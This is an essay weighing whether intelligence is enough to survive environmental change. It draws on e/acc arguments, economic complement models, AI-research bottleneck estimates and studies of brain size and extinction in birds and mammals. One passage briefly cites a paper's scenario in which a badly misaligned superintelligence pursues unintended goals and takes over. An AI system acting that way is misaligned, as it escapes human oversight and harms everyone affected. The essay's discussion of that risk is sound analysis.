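# Is intelligence enough to survive a changing environment, or only necessary?

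## What the question means and how it can be tested

Biologists and economists have long asked whether intelligence is enough to survive a changing environment, and artificial intelligence (AI) has made the question practical. Some people think that species and civilisations survive change by getting smarter, and that humanity's main task is therefore to scale up AI. Others agree that intelligence matters but argue that survival seems to have required other things too, such as working institutions, moral restraint, inherited know-how and material resources. Intelligence here means the ability to learn, predict and solve problems across many situations.

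Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who left quantum computing to found the chip company Extropic, is a vocal and fairly systematic defender of the first view. Under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, he also founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. He explained his reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* and discussed it again in 2026 with the physicist Steve Hsu in Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*.

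### Accelerate or die

Verdon's notes start from Jeremy England's work in physics on dissipative adaptation, the idea that matter under a steady supply of energy rearranges itself to capture more of that energy and release it as heat. Living things do this well, and their copies do it better still, so Verdon treats evolution as a special case of the same tendency. In this view, intelligence is adaptation on a shorter timescale, because a creature that can spot useful patterns in its surroundings does not have to wait for its descendants to evolve a response.

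In the interview, Verdon argues that every system that lasts is trying to persist, and that to do so it has to predict its environment well enough to avoid being destroyed by surprise. The environment keeps getting more complex because everything else in it is adapting too, so the system has to get smarter. One that stays as it is slowly loses fitness and dies out. Verdon's slogan is "accelerate or die". He adds a rough model of progress in which discoveries arrive at random, like calls at a switchboard, at a rate that depends on how many highly intelligent minds are working in parallel. AI raises that rate by multiplying the minds.

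*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) makes a similar argument. It accepts that runaway computation could overload the biosphere but still rejects slowing down because, it argues, a changing environment eliminates whatever stops adapting.

Read closely, though, this is an argument that intelligence is necessary. If standing still means death, it follows that survivors did not stand still. It does not follow that those who kept moving survived. "Accelerate or die" is perfectly compatible with accelerating and dying. The physics doesn't close the gap either, because it concerns which kinds of matter become common overall, and no particular lineage gets a guarantee from that. (A wildfire is also very good at turning free energy into heat.)

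Verdon's own account of what survival requires includes much more than intelligence, most importantly variance. He draws on Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which states that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness within it. If all members are identical, selection has nothing to act on. He applies the same idea to societies, where many firms try many things, the market rewards what works, and the failures close. He objects to central control mainly because a planned system only exploits what has already been found to work, while markets also keep exploring, in the computer science sense of those terms. He also wants AI power spread widely, partly through open-source models, because he thinks the greatest danger is one company or country pulling far ahead of the rest.

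Those are claims about institutions. Verdon can reply that markets are themselves intelligent, and in the notes he calls capitalism a form of intelligence. But if everything that helps a society adapt counts as intelligence, "intelligence is enough" is true by definition and no evidence can test it. Under the narrower meaning, the claim could be false, and markets, competition and dispersed power are things a society needs in addition to intelligence.

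Fisher's theorem is also hard to apply to a whole civilisation, because selection improves a population's average by removing the losers. That is tolerable for start-ups, but Verdon says in the Manifold interview that selection among whole countries would be devastating for the people living in them, which he gives as a reason why governments adapt badly. Humanity is a population of one, so if a high-variance bet fails at that scale, there is no other civilisation to learn from the failure. Even people who like fast technological progress disagree about this. In a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, debated Verdon and argued for a more careful acceleration that tries to avoid concentrated power and loss of control.

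### Necessary, sufficient, complement

Something is necessary for an outcome if the outcome does not happen without it, and sufficient if the outcome happens whenever it is present. Oxygen, for example, is necessary for a fire but not sufficient.

The question worth testing is whether, in ordinary circumstances with some people, resources and time available, adding intelligence alone would be enough for survival. The stronger claim, that intelligence is enough in any circumstances, is too easy to refute, since even the cleverest person alive would drown if dropped into the open ocean without a boat. Nobody in the debate denies this, so proving it would achieve little.

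Saying that intelligence is necessary can mean that some intelligence is necessary or that more intelligence is necessary. The case for scaling up AI rests on the second claim, but a society can fail even when its libraries already hold all the understanding it needed.

If intelligence is necessary but not sufficient, it needs complements, which are the other things required to produce a result, such as trust, materials or time for testing. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei borrows an example from economics, in which pilots need planes. The scarcest complement is the bottleneck, which limits the result however much intelligence is added. The political scientist Fukuyama argues similarly in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* that AI cannot build a new society by itself.

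### Survival of what?

"Survive" hides at least three outcomes, and the answer to the question changes from one to the next.

A species does not generally need intelligence to survive a changing environment. Bacteria have survived every recorded mass extinction without a nervous system because they are numerous, varied and quick to reproduce. Verdon could correctly say that they adapted through evolution, but evolution is not the ability to learn and solve problems, which is the sense of intelligence being tested. Humans are different, because they live almost everywhere by using clothing, fire, tools and food processing that somebody had to work out. Whether extra intelligence protects other animals has to be tested with data.

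A civilisation survives only if its cities, records, trade and division of labour keep going, and these can collapse while the species lives on in scattered villages. Intelligence is surely necessary for a civilisation. Institutions are also hard to ignore here, because a civilisation consists largely of them.

Civilisation could also survive without human beings, and Verdon's thinking allows for this. He wants to prolong civilisation, and the notes disclaim any particular loyalty to biology as its carrier. In the interview he says that a lineage has to change to keep its fit with the world, but that if it changes very fast it stops resembling what it set out to preserve. He lists the routes that seem open to humans: stay as they are and fade out, redesign their own genes, merge with machines, or be followed by machines with no human anchor at all. He expects all of these to happen and says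 he is at peace with it. Somebody who wants human beings to be around in a thousand years could accept his whole argument and still regard some of the outcomes he counts as success as human extinction.

Flourishing means living well by several measures, which is more than staying alive. Tyler VanderWeele and Jonathan Teubner, of Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, give a usable account of it in *Flourishing Considerations for AI* (2026). They count people as flourishing to the degree that every part of their lives is going well, and they include the communities and surroundings those people live in. They measure it with twelve questions, two for each of six domains: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. They regard the first five as ends in themselves and financial security as a means to the others. They don't claim the list is complete. It omits freedom,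 for example, though an older scheme by Carol Ryff that they discuss includes autonomy.

The distinction between ends and means matters a lot for the sufficiency claim, because intelligence is mostly a means. VanderWeele and Teubner observe that many of AI's potential benefits are also means, while many of its threats are to ends, such as relationships that a chatbot companion displaces. A society could grow richer and better at prediction every year while its members became lonelier, and by VanderWeele and Teubner's measure it would be getting worse in part. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, argue similarly that in AI design, preventing harm is "necessary but incomplete", since a system can be safe without helping anyone live well. They add that what makes up a good life varies with culture and circumstance, so even a very intelligent system would have no single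 quantity to maximize.

Verdon is wary of measuring progress by pleasure and pain because he considers them noisy signals of whether an organism is likely to persist. He prefers to measure the energy a civilisation captures and uses, on the Kardashev scale. But he doesn't quite stick to this measure. Asked for his nightmare, he described a world government with a single all-powerful AI that manufactures its citizens' consent, and said he would rather die than let it happen. He predicts that such a world would eventually perish through stagnation, but the strength of his reaction suggests that he would object even if it lasted.

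### Could intelligence build the rest?

The most serious argument that intelligence is enough is that it can build the rest of what survival requires. Intelligence does need complements, such as courts, laboratories, vaccines, treaties and accounting, but people invented all of these. If a society lacks one, enough intelligence would produce it, along with a plan for getting it adopted. On this view, a missing complement is a problem nobody has solved yet rather than an independent obstacle.

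Verdon uses a form of this idea when he says the antidote to harmful AI is better AI that strengthens every other system, from computer networks to biology. A reader in the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* makes a related argument. The reader accepts that there may be some hard limits, but doesn't see how anyone can be confident that most of the bottlenecks people list are impossible to speed up or get around.

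*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents a more formal version as an objection and answers it. According to the objection, superintelligence may turn out badly misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, in which case it takes over and other problems stop mattering. Otherwise it is aligned, and people can use it to solve the other problems. Alignment is therefore the only thing to work on beforehand. The paper answers that many problems need preparation now. It expects an intelligence explosion to bring tools for coordination and competent governance, but it also lists challenges that people have to meet before they can benefit from those tools, including the risk that whoever controls the superintelligence seizes power. Even the objection arguably treats intelligence alone as insufficient, because it also requires alignment, which is probably the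 largest complement to intelligence.

History gives some support to the argument that intelligence is enough, since people built courts, insurance and sewers partly by thinking. But the argument is very easy to make unfalsifiable, because after any failure a defender can say that there wasn't enough intelligence yet.

If intelligence builds its own complements, then increases in capability should produce the missing inputs before the damage is done. Evidence in favour would be a case where people or machines got better at solving problems, little else changed, and the missing institution or tool appeared in time as a result. The clearest evidence against would be a case where people understood the danger, knew a remedy and had the means to apply it, but still did not. Better problem-solving could add little there, unless it also changed what people wanted or stood to gain. Failures from ignorance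 are less informative, because both sides would expect people to fail when they lack intelligence or knowledge.

Timing should be considered separately, because an institution that takes thirty years to earn trust cannot help against a threat that arrives in five, even if a clever enough planner could have designed the institution on the first day.

### The arithmetic of complements

Economists have a compact way to write the difference between an input that needs partners and one that can replace them. Let I stand for intelligence, R for everything else bundled together (know-how, trust, factories), and Y for the result, say how well a society copes with a shock. If the two are complements, one simple formula is

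Y = 1/(0.5/I + 0.5/R)

With both inputs at 1, Y is 1. If R stays at 1 and intelligence rises tenfold, the bottom of the fraction becomes 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55, and Y rises to about 1.82. If intelligence rises a hundredfold instead, Y is about 1.98. Further increases add almost nothing, because the 0.5/R term stays at 0.5 and Y can never pass 2. Doubling R while I is 10 raises Y to about 3.33, which no amount of intelligence could do with R at 1.

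Compare a formula in which the inputs substitute for each other:

Y = (0.5√I + 0.5√R)²

With R still at 1, intelligence of 10 gives 4.33 and intelligence of 100 gives 30.25, and the result keeps rising without limit as intelligence increases. Even with R at zero, intelligence of 100 gives 25, whereas the first formula gives zero when R is zero.

"Sufficient" can now be put in numbers. Suppose surviving the shock requires a Y of 1.5. Under the first formula, an intelligence of 3 is enough without any change in R. If the shock requires a Y of 3, no amount of intelligence is enough under the first formula unless R improves, while an intelligence of about 6 would be enough under the second. So for the same society with the same inputs, intelligence may be sufficient for a mild challenge but not for a severe one. Arguments about whether intelligence "is enough" often don't specify how severe the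 challenge is.

Both formulas belong to a family whose members differ in one number, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace the other. The inputs are complements if the elasticity is below one, as in the first formula, where it is one half, and substitutes if it is above one, as in the second, where it is two. The weights and elasticities in the example were chosen only to make the arithmetic easy, but economists do use this family in their research. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model the whole economy as tasks with an elasticity below one, which they call weak links. In their simplest illustration, if every task but one is in infinite supply, total output equals the output of the remaining task.

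Which formula describes reality is an empirical question, and a surprisingly hard one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested it for AI research, where the inputs are thinking and computing power. They collected data on staff, wages, chips and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and estimated how far the labs shifted from people to chips as chips got cheaper relative to wages. Their basic model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means the inputs are strong substitutes. They then measured the second input as the number of experiments a lab could run near the size of its largest models, instead of raw computing power. Chips had become cheaper, but frontier models had grown so much that each of these experiments had become more expensive. The estimate from the same 27 observations fell to −0.10, which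 is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies that the inputs are near-perfect complements.

The data is rough. Whitfill and Wu had to assume, for instance, that every lab in every year spent a third as much computing on research as on training, a ratio taken from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. They don't claim to know which version is right. The answer matters because, in their model, if the inputs are complements, AI that improves its own software takes off only if new ideas get easier to find as the software improves, which they think is fairly implausible. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), too, whether computing power, data or human labour becomes a bottleneck depends on how complementary the inputs are.

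So far R has been held fixed. The argument that intelligence can build the rest amounts to the claim that R won't stay fixed. In the first formula the ceiling is always twice R, so raising R raises the ceiling. The table gives Y under that formula when R stays fixed, when each tenfold rise in intelligence adds one unit to R, when R grows with the square root of intelligence, and when R falls as intelligence rises.

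| Intelligence (I) | R stays at 1 | R = 1 + log₁₀ I | R = √I | R = 1/√I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.33 | 4.81 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 5.83 | 18.18 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | just under 2 | just under 10 | 198 | 0.02 |

In the third column, the result has no ceiling in principle, yet ten thousand times the intelligence produces only about ten times the result. The fourth column more or less supports the claim that intelligence is sufficient. The dispute is therefore more about how strongly intelligence feeds back into its complements than about whether they exist.

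The last column is included because extra capability can damage the things a society relies on. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI and may speed up the risks, because breaking one link of a chain can do great damage. His example is a criminal who uses an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

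Economic history offers some evidence on how ceilings move. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American private business had automated no new tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. (They queried ChatGPT to measure which tasks were automated when, a step they call heroic.) Improving the strong links therefore did little. Most of the gain came from automating more tasks, which relieved one bottleneck after another. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, their model projects growth of only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the entire economy behaved like the computer industry, growth in the model would become explosive around 2060, and only once the last weak links had been automated.

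Past intelligence helped raise these ceilings, but they rise slowly, at the pace of the slowest part. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds the same pattern in AI research: if the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks too slowly, those tasks come to dominate the cost of research and growth slows. The formulas for Y also leave out time. They give the result once R has adjusted, but a shock may do its damage before then.

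### Choosing cases

Nobody can rerun a civilisation with twice the intelligence and the same institutions, so the next best test is to compare episodes in which one factor differs and the others are roughly alike. Eight sets of cases come reasonably close to this.

Animal extinctions allow a comparison across many species, using relative brain size (brain size compared with what is expected for an animal's body size) as a stand-in for intelligence. Stranded explorers were capable people but lacked the local knowledge of those living nearby. Asteroids and nuclear weapons allow a comparison between a natural danger and one that intelligence created. Scientists understood both ozone depletion and carbon dioxide fairly well, but the incentives to act were very different. COVID-19 vaccines came quickly, but survival was still unequal. Mathematics and medicine differ in how much else a good idea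 needs before it counts as a result. Experiments in which AI agents share a resource are the closest to a controlled test, because researchers can swap in a more capable model without changing the rules. AI governance in 2026 is the only case whose outcome is still unknown.

For each case, we need to ask whether intelligence was needed, what else was needed, and whether more intelligence could have supplied what was missing in the time available.

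One clear counterexample refutes a universal claim, so a single well-documented failure despite ample understanding would be strong evidence that intelligence is not enough, and a single survival without intelligence would be strong evidence that it is not necessary. But a few supporting cases cannot prove a universal claim. Eight cases in which something besides intelligence was missing would not show that something besides intelligence is always missing.

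The eight cases also cannot show how often each outcome occurs. They are useful because the contrast in them is sharp, but that makes them almost certainly unrepresentative, and someone looking for cases where intelligence alone succeeded could put together a different eight. The pairs are not clean experiments either. Ozone and carbon dioxide differ in the size of the industries behind them and in the cost of alternatives, so no single factor should be credited with the whole difference. Brain size and benchmark scores are only proxies for intelligence, so a weak result may reflect a poor measure.

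Two gaps in the evidence are harder to fix. First, people can only study the history of a civilisation that lasted long enough to record it, and near misses look safer in hindsight than they were. Second, most of these cases involve intelligence at or below the level of capable human groups, and the relationship between intelligence and survival could change at higher levels that nobody has yet observed. Defenders of sufficiency can fairly make this second point, but it would be more convincing if greater intelligence already tended to improve survival within the observed range.

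## Animals: do larger brains protect a species from extinction?

If greater intelligence improves survival, it should do so among animals, which differ widely in how well they solve problems and have coped with changing environments for hundreds of millions of years. The cognitive buffer hypothesis proposes that a large brain protects an animal from environmental change by letting it alter its behaviour quickly. The animal can try a new food when the usual one runs out, or learn that a new predator is dangerous. A less flexible animal depends on its body and instincts still being suited to the environment.

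Biologists looked for a benefit like this because large brains have drawbacks. The human brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, according to Klotz, who doubts whether general intelligence helps a species to last (*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, 2026). Mammals with large brains also tend to spend longer in the womb, wean later and have fewer young at a time.

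Nobody can give thousands of species the same intelligence test, so most researchers use relative brain size as a proxy. They plot brain mass against body mass for many species, draw the line that fits best, and record how far above or below it each species falls. An ostrich has a big brain, but not for a bird of its size. A raven isn't much larger than a chicken but has a far heavier brain. The biologist Carlos Botero, who gives these examples in WashU's *Which came first*, calls the measure noisy but one of the better ones available for comparing large groups of animals.

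### Birds with large brains

In *Big-brained birds survive better in nature*, Sol, Székely and colleagues (2007) found that bird species with larger brains for their body size had lower adult death rates. This was the first direct test of the link. They compared published annual adult death rates in 303 wild populations of 224 species, from polar regions to the tropics, with relative brain size, allowing for shared ancestry and region. For 40 species with no brain measurement, they used the genus average, but leaving those species out didn't change the conclusion.

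Harvard Gazette's *Big brains better for birds* (2007) gives an extreme example. Some cockatoos weigh about the same as willow ptarmigan and spruce grouse but have much larger brains. Between 6% and 12% of these cockatoos die in a typical year, compared with roughly 35% of the ptarmigan and 50% of the grouse.

Other studies also link larger brains to survival. Minias and Podlaszczuk (2017), in *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds*, found that among 384 species, those with relatively larger brains had longer maximum lifespans. Møller and Erritzøe (2017), in *Brain size in birds is related to traffic accidents*, examined 3,521 birds that people had brought to a taxidermist and found that the traffic victims had relatively smaller brains than the rest, though their hearts, livers and lungs were no different. In Finland, *Predation risk in relation to brain size in alternative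 prey* compared small birds that pygmy owls had caught with birds they hadn't. The victims' skulls were 2–7% smaller, but only when the risk from owls was high.

These findings concern individual birds, but a species can do well even if its members die young. To stay steady, a population only has to replace the birds that die. If half the spruce grouse die each year, each pair has to raise about one chick to adulthood per year. If a tenth of the cockatoos die each year, each pair has to raise about one every five years. Both populations could last indefinitely at those rates, so the death rate alone is little help in judging which species is closer to extinction.

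Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero (2017), in *Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds*, came closer to measuring the survival of whole populations. They estimated how much the numbers of 126 land bird species varied from year to year, using the North American Breeding Bird Survey, in which volunteers drive fixed routes every year and count the birds they see or hear. A population that varies less is less likely to fall to zero. Populations of small-brained species were less stable where the climate was more variable, while those of large-brained species were fairly steady in both stable and variable climates.

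Brain size and the other traits in the full statistical model together explained only about 22% of the differences in stability. Migratory birds also kept stable numbers in every kind of climate, presumably because they leave before the bad part of the year. Migration requires some navigation, but not working out a new way to survive winter. When Fristoe and colleagues accounted for the way crowded populations limit their own growth, they could use only 27 species, and the brain effect was borderline. It was statistically significant with one version of the bird family tree but narrowly missed significance on average across a thousand versions.

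The ptarmigan has a small brain but lives in some of the harshest and most variable places in North America, which is evidence that a large brain is not the only way to cope. Botero suggests that it evolved to be sturdy rather than smart.

### Which came first?

The cognitive buffer hypothesis also includes a historical claim, that variable environments caused large brains to evolve. This claim is relevant to Verdon's argument that a changing world forces whatever lives in it to get smarter or die out.

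Fristoe and colleagues tested whether variable habitats drive the evolution of large brains, using 1,288 bird species that don't migrate. They classified each species as large-brained or not and its habitat as variable or stable, then used the family tree to estimate how often lineages had moved between categories. Large brains were generally about as likely to evolve in stable habitats as in variable ones, and under some definitions of the categories, they were more likely to evolve in stable ones. Parrots, for example, seem to have evolved large brains in tropical forests with very steady climates.

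The data strongly support the opposite sequence, in which lineages that already had large brains were more likely to end up in variable habitats. They either colonised those habitats or survived there while the climate changed, and the analysis can't distinguish between the two. The second possibility would be a direct example of intelligence helping a lineage survive change.

Even in a stable climate, parrots might have faced variability in their food. Many eat seeds and fruits containing toxins, so they have to vary their diet and remember where and when different trees bear fruit. Fristoe and colleagues mention this possibility but worry that the hypothesis becomes too vague to test if "variability" includes every difficulty a bird might face.

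### Innovation and the kind of threat

Ducatez, Sol and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioural plasticity is associated with reduced extinction risk in birds*, looked at birds' recorded behaviour instead of brain size. They searched 204 ornithology journals and collected more than 3,800 reports of birds eating a new food or using a new technique to get food. For example, yellow-rumped warblers in Saskatchewan entered a heated milking parlour during a cold spell to eat the dormant flies, and cormorants in New Zealand learned to fish in the water churned up behind ferries.

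They then compared these records with the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's ranking of species from "least concern" to "critically endangered". Across 8,641 species, birds with at least one recorded innovation were at lower risk of extinction than birds with none. Among the 1,248 species with recorded innovations, those with more were at even lower risk. Innovative species were also more likely to have stable or growing populations.

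People may see more innovations in birds they watch more often, which could bias the result. Ducatez and colleagues adjusted for the number of scientific papers on each species and for whether it lives in cities, and reran the analysis without little-studied birds. The main result held. I still expect rarity itself to cause some bias, because people have fewer chances to see an innovation in a species with fifty members left, even if biologists have written many papers about it.

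Most birds in danger face several threats at once, so Ducatez and colleagues compared species exposed to each threat with species that were not. Innovation reduced the risk from habitat destruction but made no detectable difference to the risk from invasive species or from overexploitation, which includes hunting and trapping.

That makes sense because the innovations counted were new ways of finding food, which help when a forest disappears along with the food it provided but do very little against hunting. Daniel Sol adds in McGill's *Innovative birds are less vulnerable to extinction* that the most innovative species have longer generations, which leaves them more exposed to hunting.

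The death rates above show how large this effect could be. If hunters start killing an extra tenth of the adults every year, a population that used to lose 50% will lose 60%, and will have to raise a fifth more young to adulthood to keep its numbers up. A population that used to lose 10% will lose 20%, so it will have to raise twice as many as before. The long-lived, large-brained bird is in much more trouble because of the slow breeding that came with its brain.

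Even where innovation helps a species settle in a new environment, it may not be the most important factor. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* (Wang and Liu, 2021) used 12,269 records covering 247 species to study what happens after people release birds in countries where they don't naturally live. More innovative species were more likely to establish themselves. However, the number of birds released was a better predictor, as even an innovative species needs enough members to found a population. Similarity to the home climate also mattered.

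### Mammals give a different answer

In 2016 Eric Abelson compared the relative brain sizes of several hundred living mammal species with their Red List status and found that larger-brained species were more likely to be endangered. Small-bodied species with relatively large brains appeared to be at greatest risk. In Stanford's account of the research, Abelson suggests that a large brain's energy needs could make an animal more vulnerable when food is scarce, and that intelligence can't solve some problems, such as polluted water for an aquatic mammal. He says the study found a correlation and did not establish the cause.

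González-Voyer and colleagues reached a similar result in the same year and proposed a mechanism. In Klotz's summary of their work, larger brains put mammals at greater risk by lengthening pregnancy, delaying weaning and limiting litter size. Their title describes the effect as indirect. A larger brain may still help an animal find food and avoid predators, but the harm to the species from slower reproduction outweighs that benefit, at least under the pressures mammals face now.

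Evidence from the past seems to contradict both studies. In *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022) looked at the period from about 115,000 to 500 years ago, when a large share of the world's big land mammals died out as climates shifted and humans spread. Brains don't fossilise, so they measured the space inside the skulls of 50 extinct and 291 living species. The surviving species had larger brains for their body size.

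The estimated difference in brain size between surviving and extinct species depends heavily on the method. Survivors' brains were 83% larger when Dembitzer and colleagues fitted one line through all the species, 53% larger when they gave each order of mammals (carnivores, primates and so on) its own baseline, and 14% larger when they used a full family tree.

The smallest figure is probably the most reliable. Giant ground sloths, the armoured glyptodonts and the giant relatives of wombats all had small brains, but they also lived in South America or Australia, where the extinctions were worst and the animals had never met human hunters. Comparing them with elephants and bears therefore mixes the effect of brain size with the effects of ancestry and location. Accounting for ancestry removes some of this problem, though it can't fully separate the effect of a small brain from that of inexperience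 with people.

The remaining effect looks real. When Dembitzer and colleagues added brain size to a model that predicted extinction from body mass and ancestry, the model improved clearly, even after a penalty for the extra variable. Body mass was the most important factor, and big animals fared worse. They found no sign that brains had evolved faster in the species that survived. As with the birds, larger brains had evolved for other reasons and helped when conditions changed.

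### Why the results conflict

The studies didn't all ask the same thing, which is easier to see side by side.

| Study | Animals | Proxy for intelligence | Measure of survival | Did the brainier or more innovative species do better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol and colleagues | 224 bird species | Relative brain size | Adult deaths per year | Yes |
| Fristoe and colleagues | 126 bird species | Relative brain size | Steady numbers in variable climates | Yes |
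| Ducatez and colleagues | 8,641 bird species | Recorded feeding innovations | Red List status | Yes, where habitat loss was the threat |
| Abelson, at Stanford | Several hundred living mammal species | Relative brain size | Red List status | No, especially with small bodies |
| González-Voyer and colleagues | Living mammals | Brain size | Risk of extinction | No, because of slow breeding |
| Dembitzer and colleagues | 341 living and extinct mammal species | Skull volume for body mass | Surviving the Late Quaternary | Yes |

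Distinguishing the survival of individuals from the survival of species resolves some of the conflict. A large brain can help each animal live longer but also make the species slower to recover from losses. According to *Coevolution of relative brain size and life expectancy in parrots*, larger-brained parrot species live longer, but longer-lived species are also more likely to be at risk.

Ducatez and colleagues held generation length constant, in effect comparing species that breed equally slowly. This is a good way to test whether flexible behaviour helps, but a poor way to test whether a bigger brain would make a species safer overall, because in nature bigger brains tend to come with slower breeding. Flexible behaviour can therefore help even if a bigger brain doesn't make a species safer, and quoting only one of these results could support either side of the argument.

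The two mammal studies also differ in the body sizes they cover. Abelson found the worst outcomes among small animals with large brains, while Dembitzer and colleagues left out everything lighter than 1.4 kilograms, which excludes most small mammals. A large animal can usually last longer without food, so it may be better able to meet the energy needs of a large brain. But in a later study, published in 2019, Abelson found that large brains reduced extinction risk in Carnivora, the order that includes cats, dogs and bears.

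The modern data also cover only survivors, since every mammal on today's Red List comes from a lineage that made it through the Late Quaternary. If that period removed many of the large animals with small brains, the modern data are missing some of the species that would look most vulnerable today, which would make small brains look safer than they are. I don't know how much of the conflict this explains, but it should bias the modern results in the direction Abelson found.

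Finally, brain size may reflect some mental abilities but not others. Audet, Couture and colleagues (2024), in *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild*, tested 203 birds from 15 species. In some tasks, the birds had to pull, flip, pierce or drag an obstacle to reach food. In others, they had to learn which colour marked a reward, relearn it after the colours switched, or go round a transparent barrier instead of pecking at it. Species with larger brains were better at the obstacle tasks, and so were species that invent new feeding techniques in the wild. Neither brain size nor innovation predicted how well species did on the learning and self-control tests.

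Relative brain size reflects some problem-solving ability in songbirds, but it is not a general measure of intelligence. Wang and Liu found no correlation between brain size and recorded innovation among 144 introduced bird species. Botero thinks the link between relative brain size and cognitive ability is weaker in mammals than in birds. If he's right, the mammal studies may reflect the drawbacks of growing a large brain more than the benefits of intelligence to a species.

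The evidence suggests that flexible behaviour modestly helps species survive changes in food and climate, but that its drawbacks can outweigh this benefit when something keeps killing the adults. Intelligence is therefore far from enough. Many parrots, primates and whales are among the most flexible animals alive and also among the most endangered.

### Getting along without intelligence

The studies so far compare larger brains with smaller ones, but far simpler evidence shows that a species can survive without much of a brain at all. In Mayr and Sagan (1996), *The Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan debated whether anyone on other planets might be sending radio signals. Sagan thought intelligence was likely to evolve on many planets because, other things being equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid".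 Mayr replied that life on Earth refutes this, since bacteria, fungi and plants never became smart, and millions of species "get along fine without high intelligence".

Mayr pointed out that eyes have evolved independently scores of times, whereas high intelligence has evolved once, in perhaps 50 billion species. He suggested that either natural selection might not favour high intelligence, or high intelligence might be extraordinarily difficult to evolve because it requires a brain that uses a lot of energy, a long childhood and a rare combination of circumstances.

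Intelligence may be rare because selection doesn't favour it, which would count against its value for survival, or because it is hard to evolve, in which case it could be extremely valuable to the one species that has it. Rarity alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so Mayr's argument is much stronger evidence that species don't need intelligence than that it doesn't help them. Sagan also objected that bacteria-like organisms did evolve intelligence, in the sense that they were our ancestors, and that Earth has billions of years of evolution left. That is a fair reply about how often intelligence might appear, but the lineages that remained bacteria have survived without it.

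Klotz concludes that general intelligence is not necessary for extraordinary evolutionary success, and that its long-term value remains unproven. He notes that cyanobacteria have existed for around three billion years, horseshoe crabs for more than 450 million, sharks for more than 400 million and crocodilians for about 250 million. He also describes sulphur bacteria whose form has barely changed in 2.3 billion years. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, so horseshoe crabs have lasted roughly 1,500 times as long.

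Comparing horseshoe crabs with humans is unfair, though, because horseshoe crabs are a lineage of many species, most of them extinct, while *Homo sapiens* is a single species. No individual species of horseshoe crab has lasted 450 million years. It would be fairer to compare the horseshoe crab lineage with the mammals, which go back more than 200 million years and include us, or to compare *Homo sapiens* with other single species. Mayr assumed that a species lasts about 100,000 years on average, although he noted that widespread ones can last for millions. By these rough numbers, the 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed look fairly ordinary.

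Klotz also admits to survivorship bias. Ancient lineages that are still around are easier to list than the equally simple ones that vanished. So such a list shows that living without intelligence can work, but not that it is a safe strategy.

The bacteria that survived for an immense time without changing are also relevant to "accelerate or die". Their surroundings were apparently very stable, so the environment doesn't always get harder for every lineage, and one in the right place can stay as it is. This isn't evidence that a lineage can survive environmental change without adapting.

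### What mass extinctions can and can't test

In his other main argument, Klotz treats the great mass extinctions as natural experiments. If intelligence were a robust defence, cleverer animals should have survived more often. The asteroid impact 66 million years ago wiped out about 76% of species, including every dinosaur except the birds. Palaeontologists attribute survival to small bodies, varied diets, and burrowing or living in water. The surviving mammals were small and had modest brains, and larger brains evolved later, as mammals spread into the roles the dinosaurs had left. The even worse extinction 252 million years ago also spared small, adaptable animals with low energy needs. Klotz notes that brain size is not listed among the factors that predicted survival in these extinctions.

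He calls that absence "independently telling", but I think it is weak evidence. A factor can be missing from a list because researchers tested it and found no effect, or because nobody tested it. Much of the fossil evidence on mass extinctions comes from shelled sea animals such as clams, and researchers studying clams would not test whether intelligence affected survival.

A proper test would measure the skulls of victims and survivors, adjust for body size and ancestry, and check whether brain size still made a difference. Dembitzer and colleagues did this for the Late Quaternary extinction and found that it did. That extinction was much milder than the one caused by the asteroid, and humans were probably among its causes, so the result may not apply there. But it shows why a study that didn't measure brain size shouldn't be read as evidence that brain size made no difference.

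Klotz's examples of intelligent animals that went extinct have a similar weakness. Large predatory dinosaurs may have hunted in sophisticated ways, but the impact was terrible for animals of their size. Their extinction can't show whether intelligence helped animals survive unless body size is taken into account. Klotz also lists ammonites, coiled-shell relatives of squid, because they had complex mechanisms for controlling their buoyancy, but these mechanisms are not a form of intelligence.

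The weaker conclusion still holds. Many animals with small brains or none also survived the worst mass extinctions, so bacteria are not a special case.

### A species that can see the threat coming

Klotz considers the objection that no earlier species was intelligent enough to see an asteroid coming, and that a species that can might fare differently. He thinks this is fair, and agrees that only such a species could prevent a mass extinction on purpose. But he calls the objection speculative, because no species has yet used its intelligence to do this, and he thinks it has to be weighed against the dangers that intelligence creates.

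It is speculative, but it identifies a large gap. The animal studies describe flexible behaviour by individuals after their surroundings have changed. A warbler can feed itself through a cold spell by finding flies in a milking parlour, and innovative birds cope better when people clear a forest, but these birds can't prevent the cold or the clearing. None of the studies includes a species that recognised a danger in advance and removed its cause, so we can't use them to judge how much that ability is worth.

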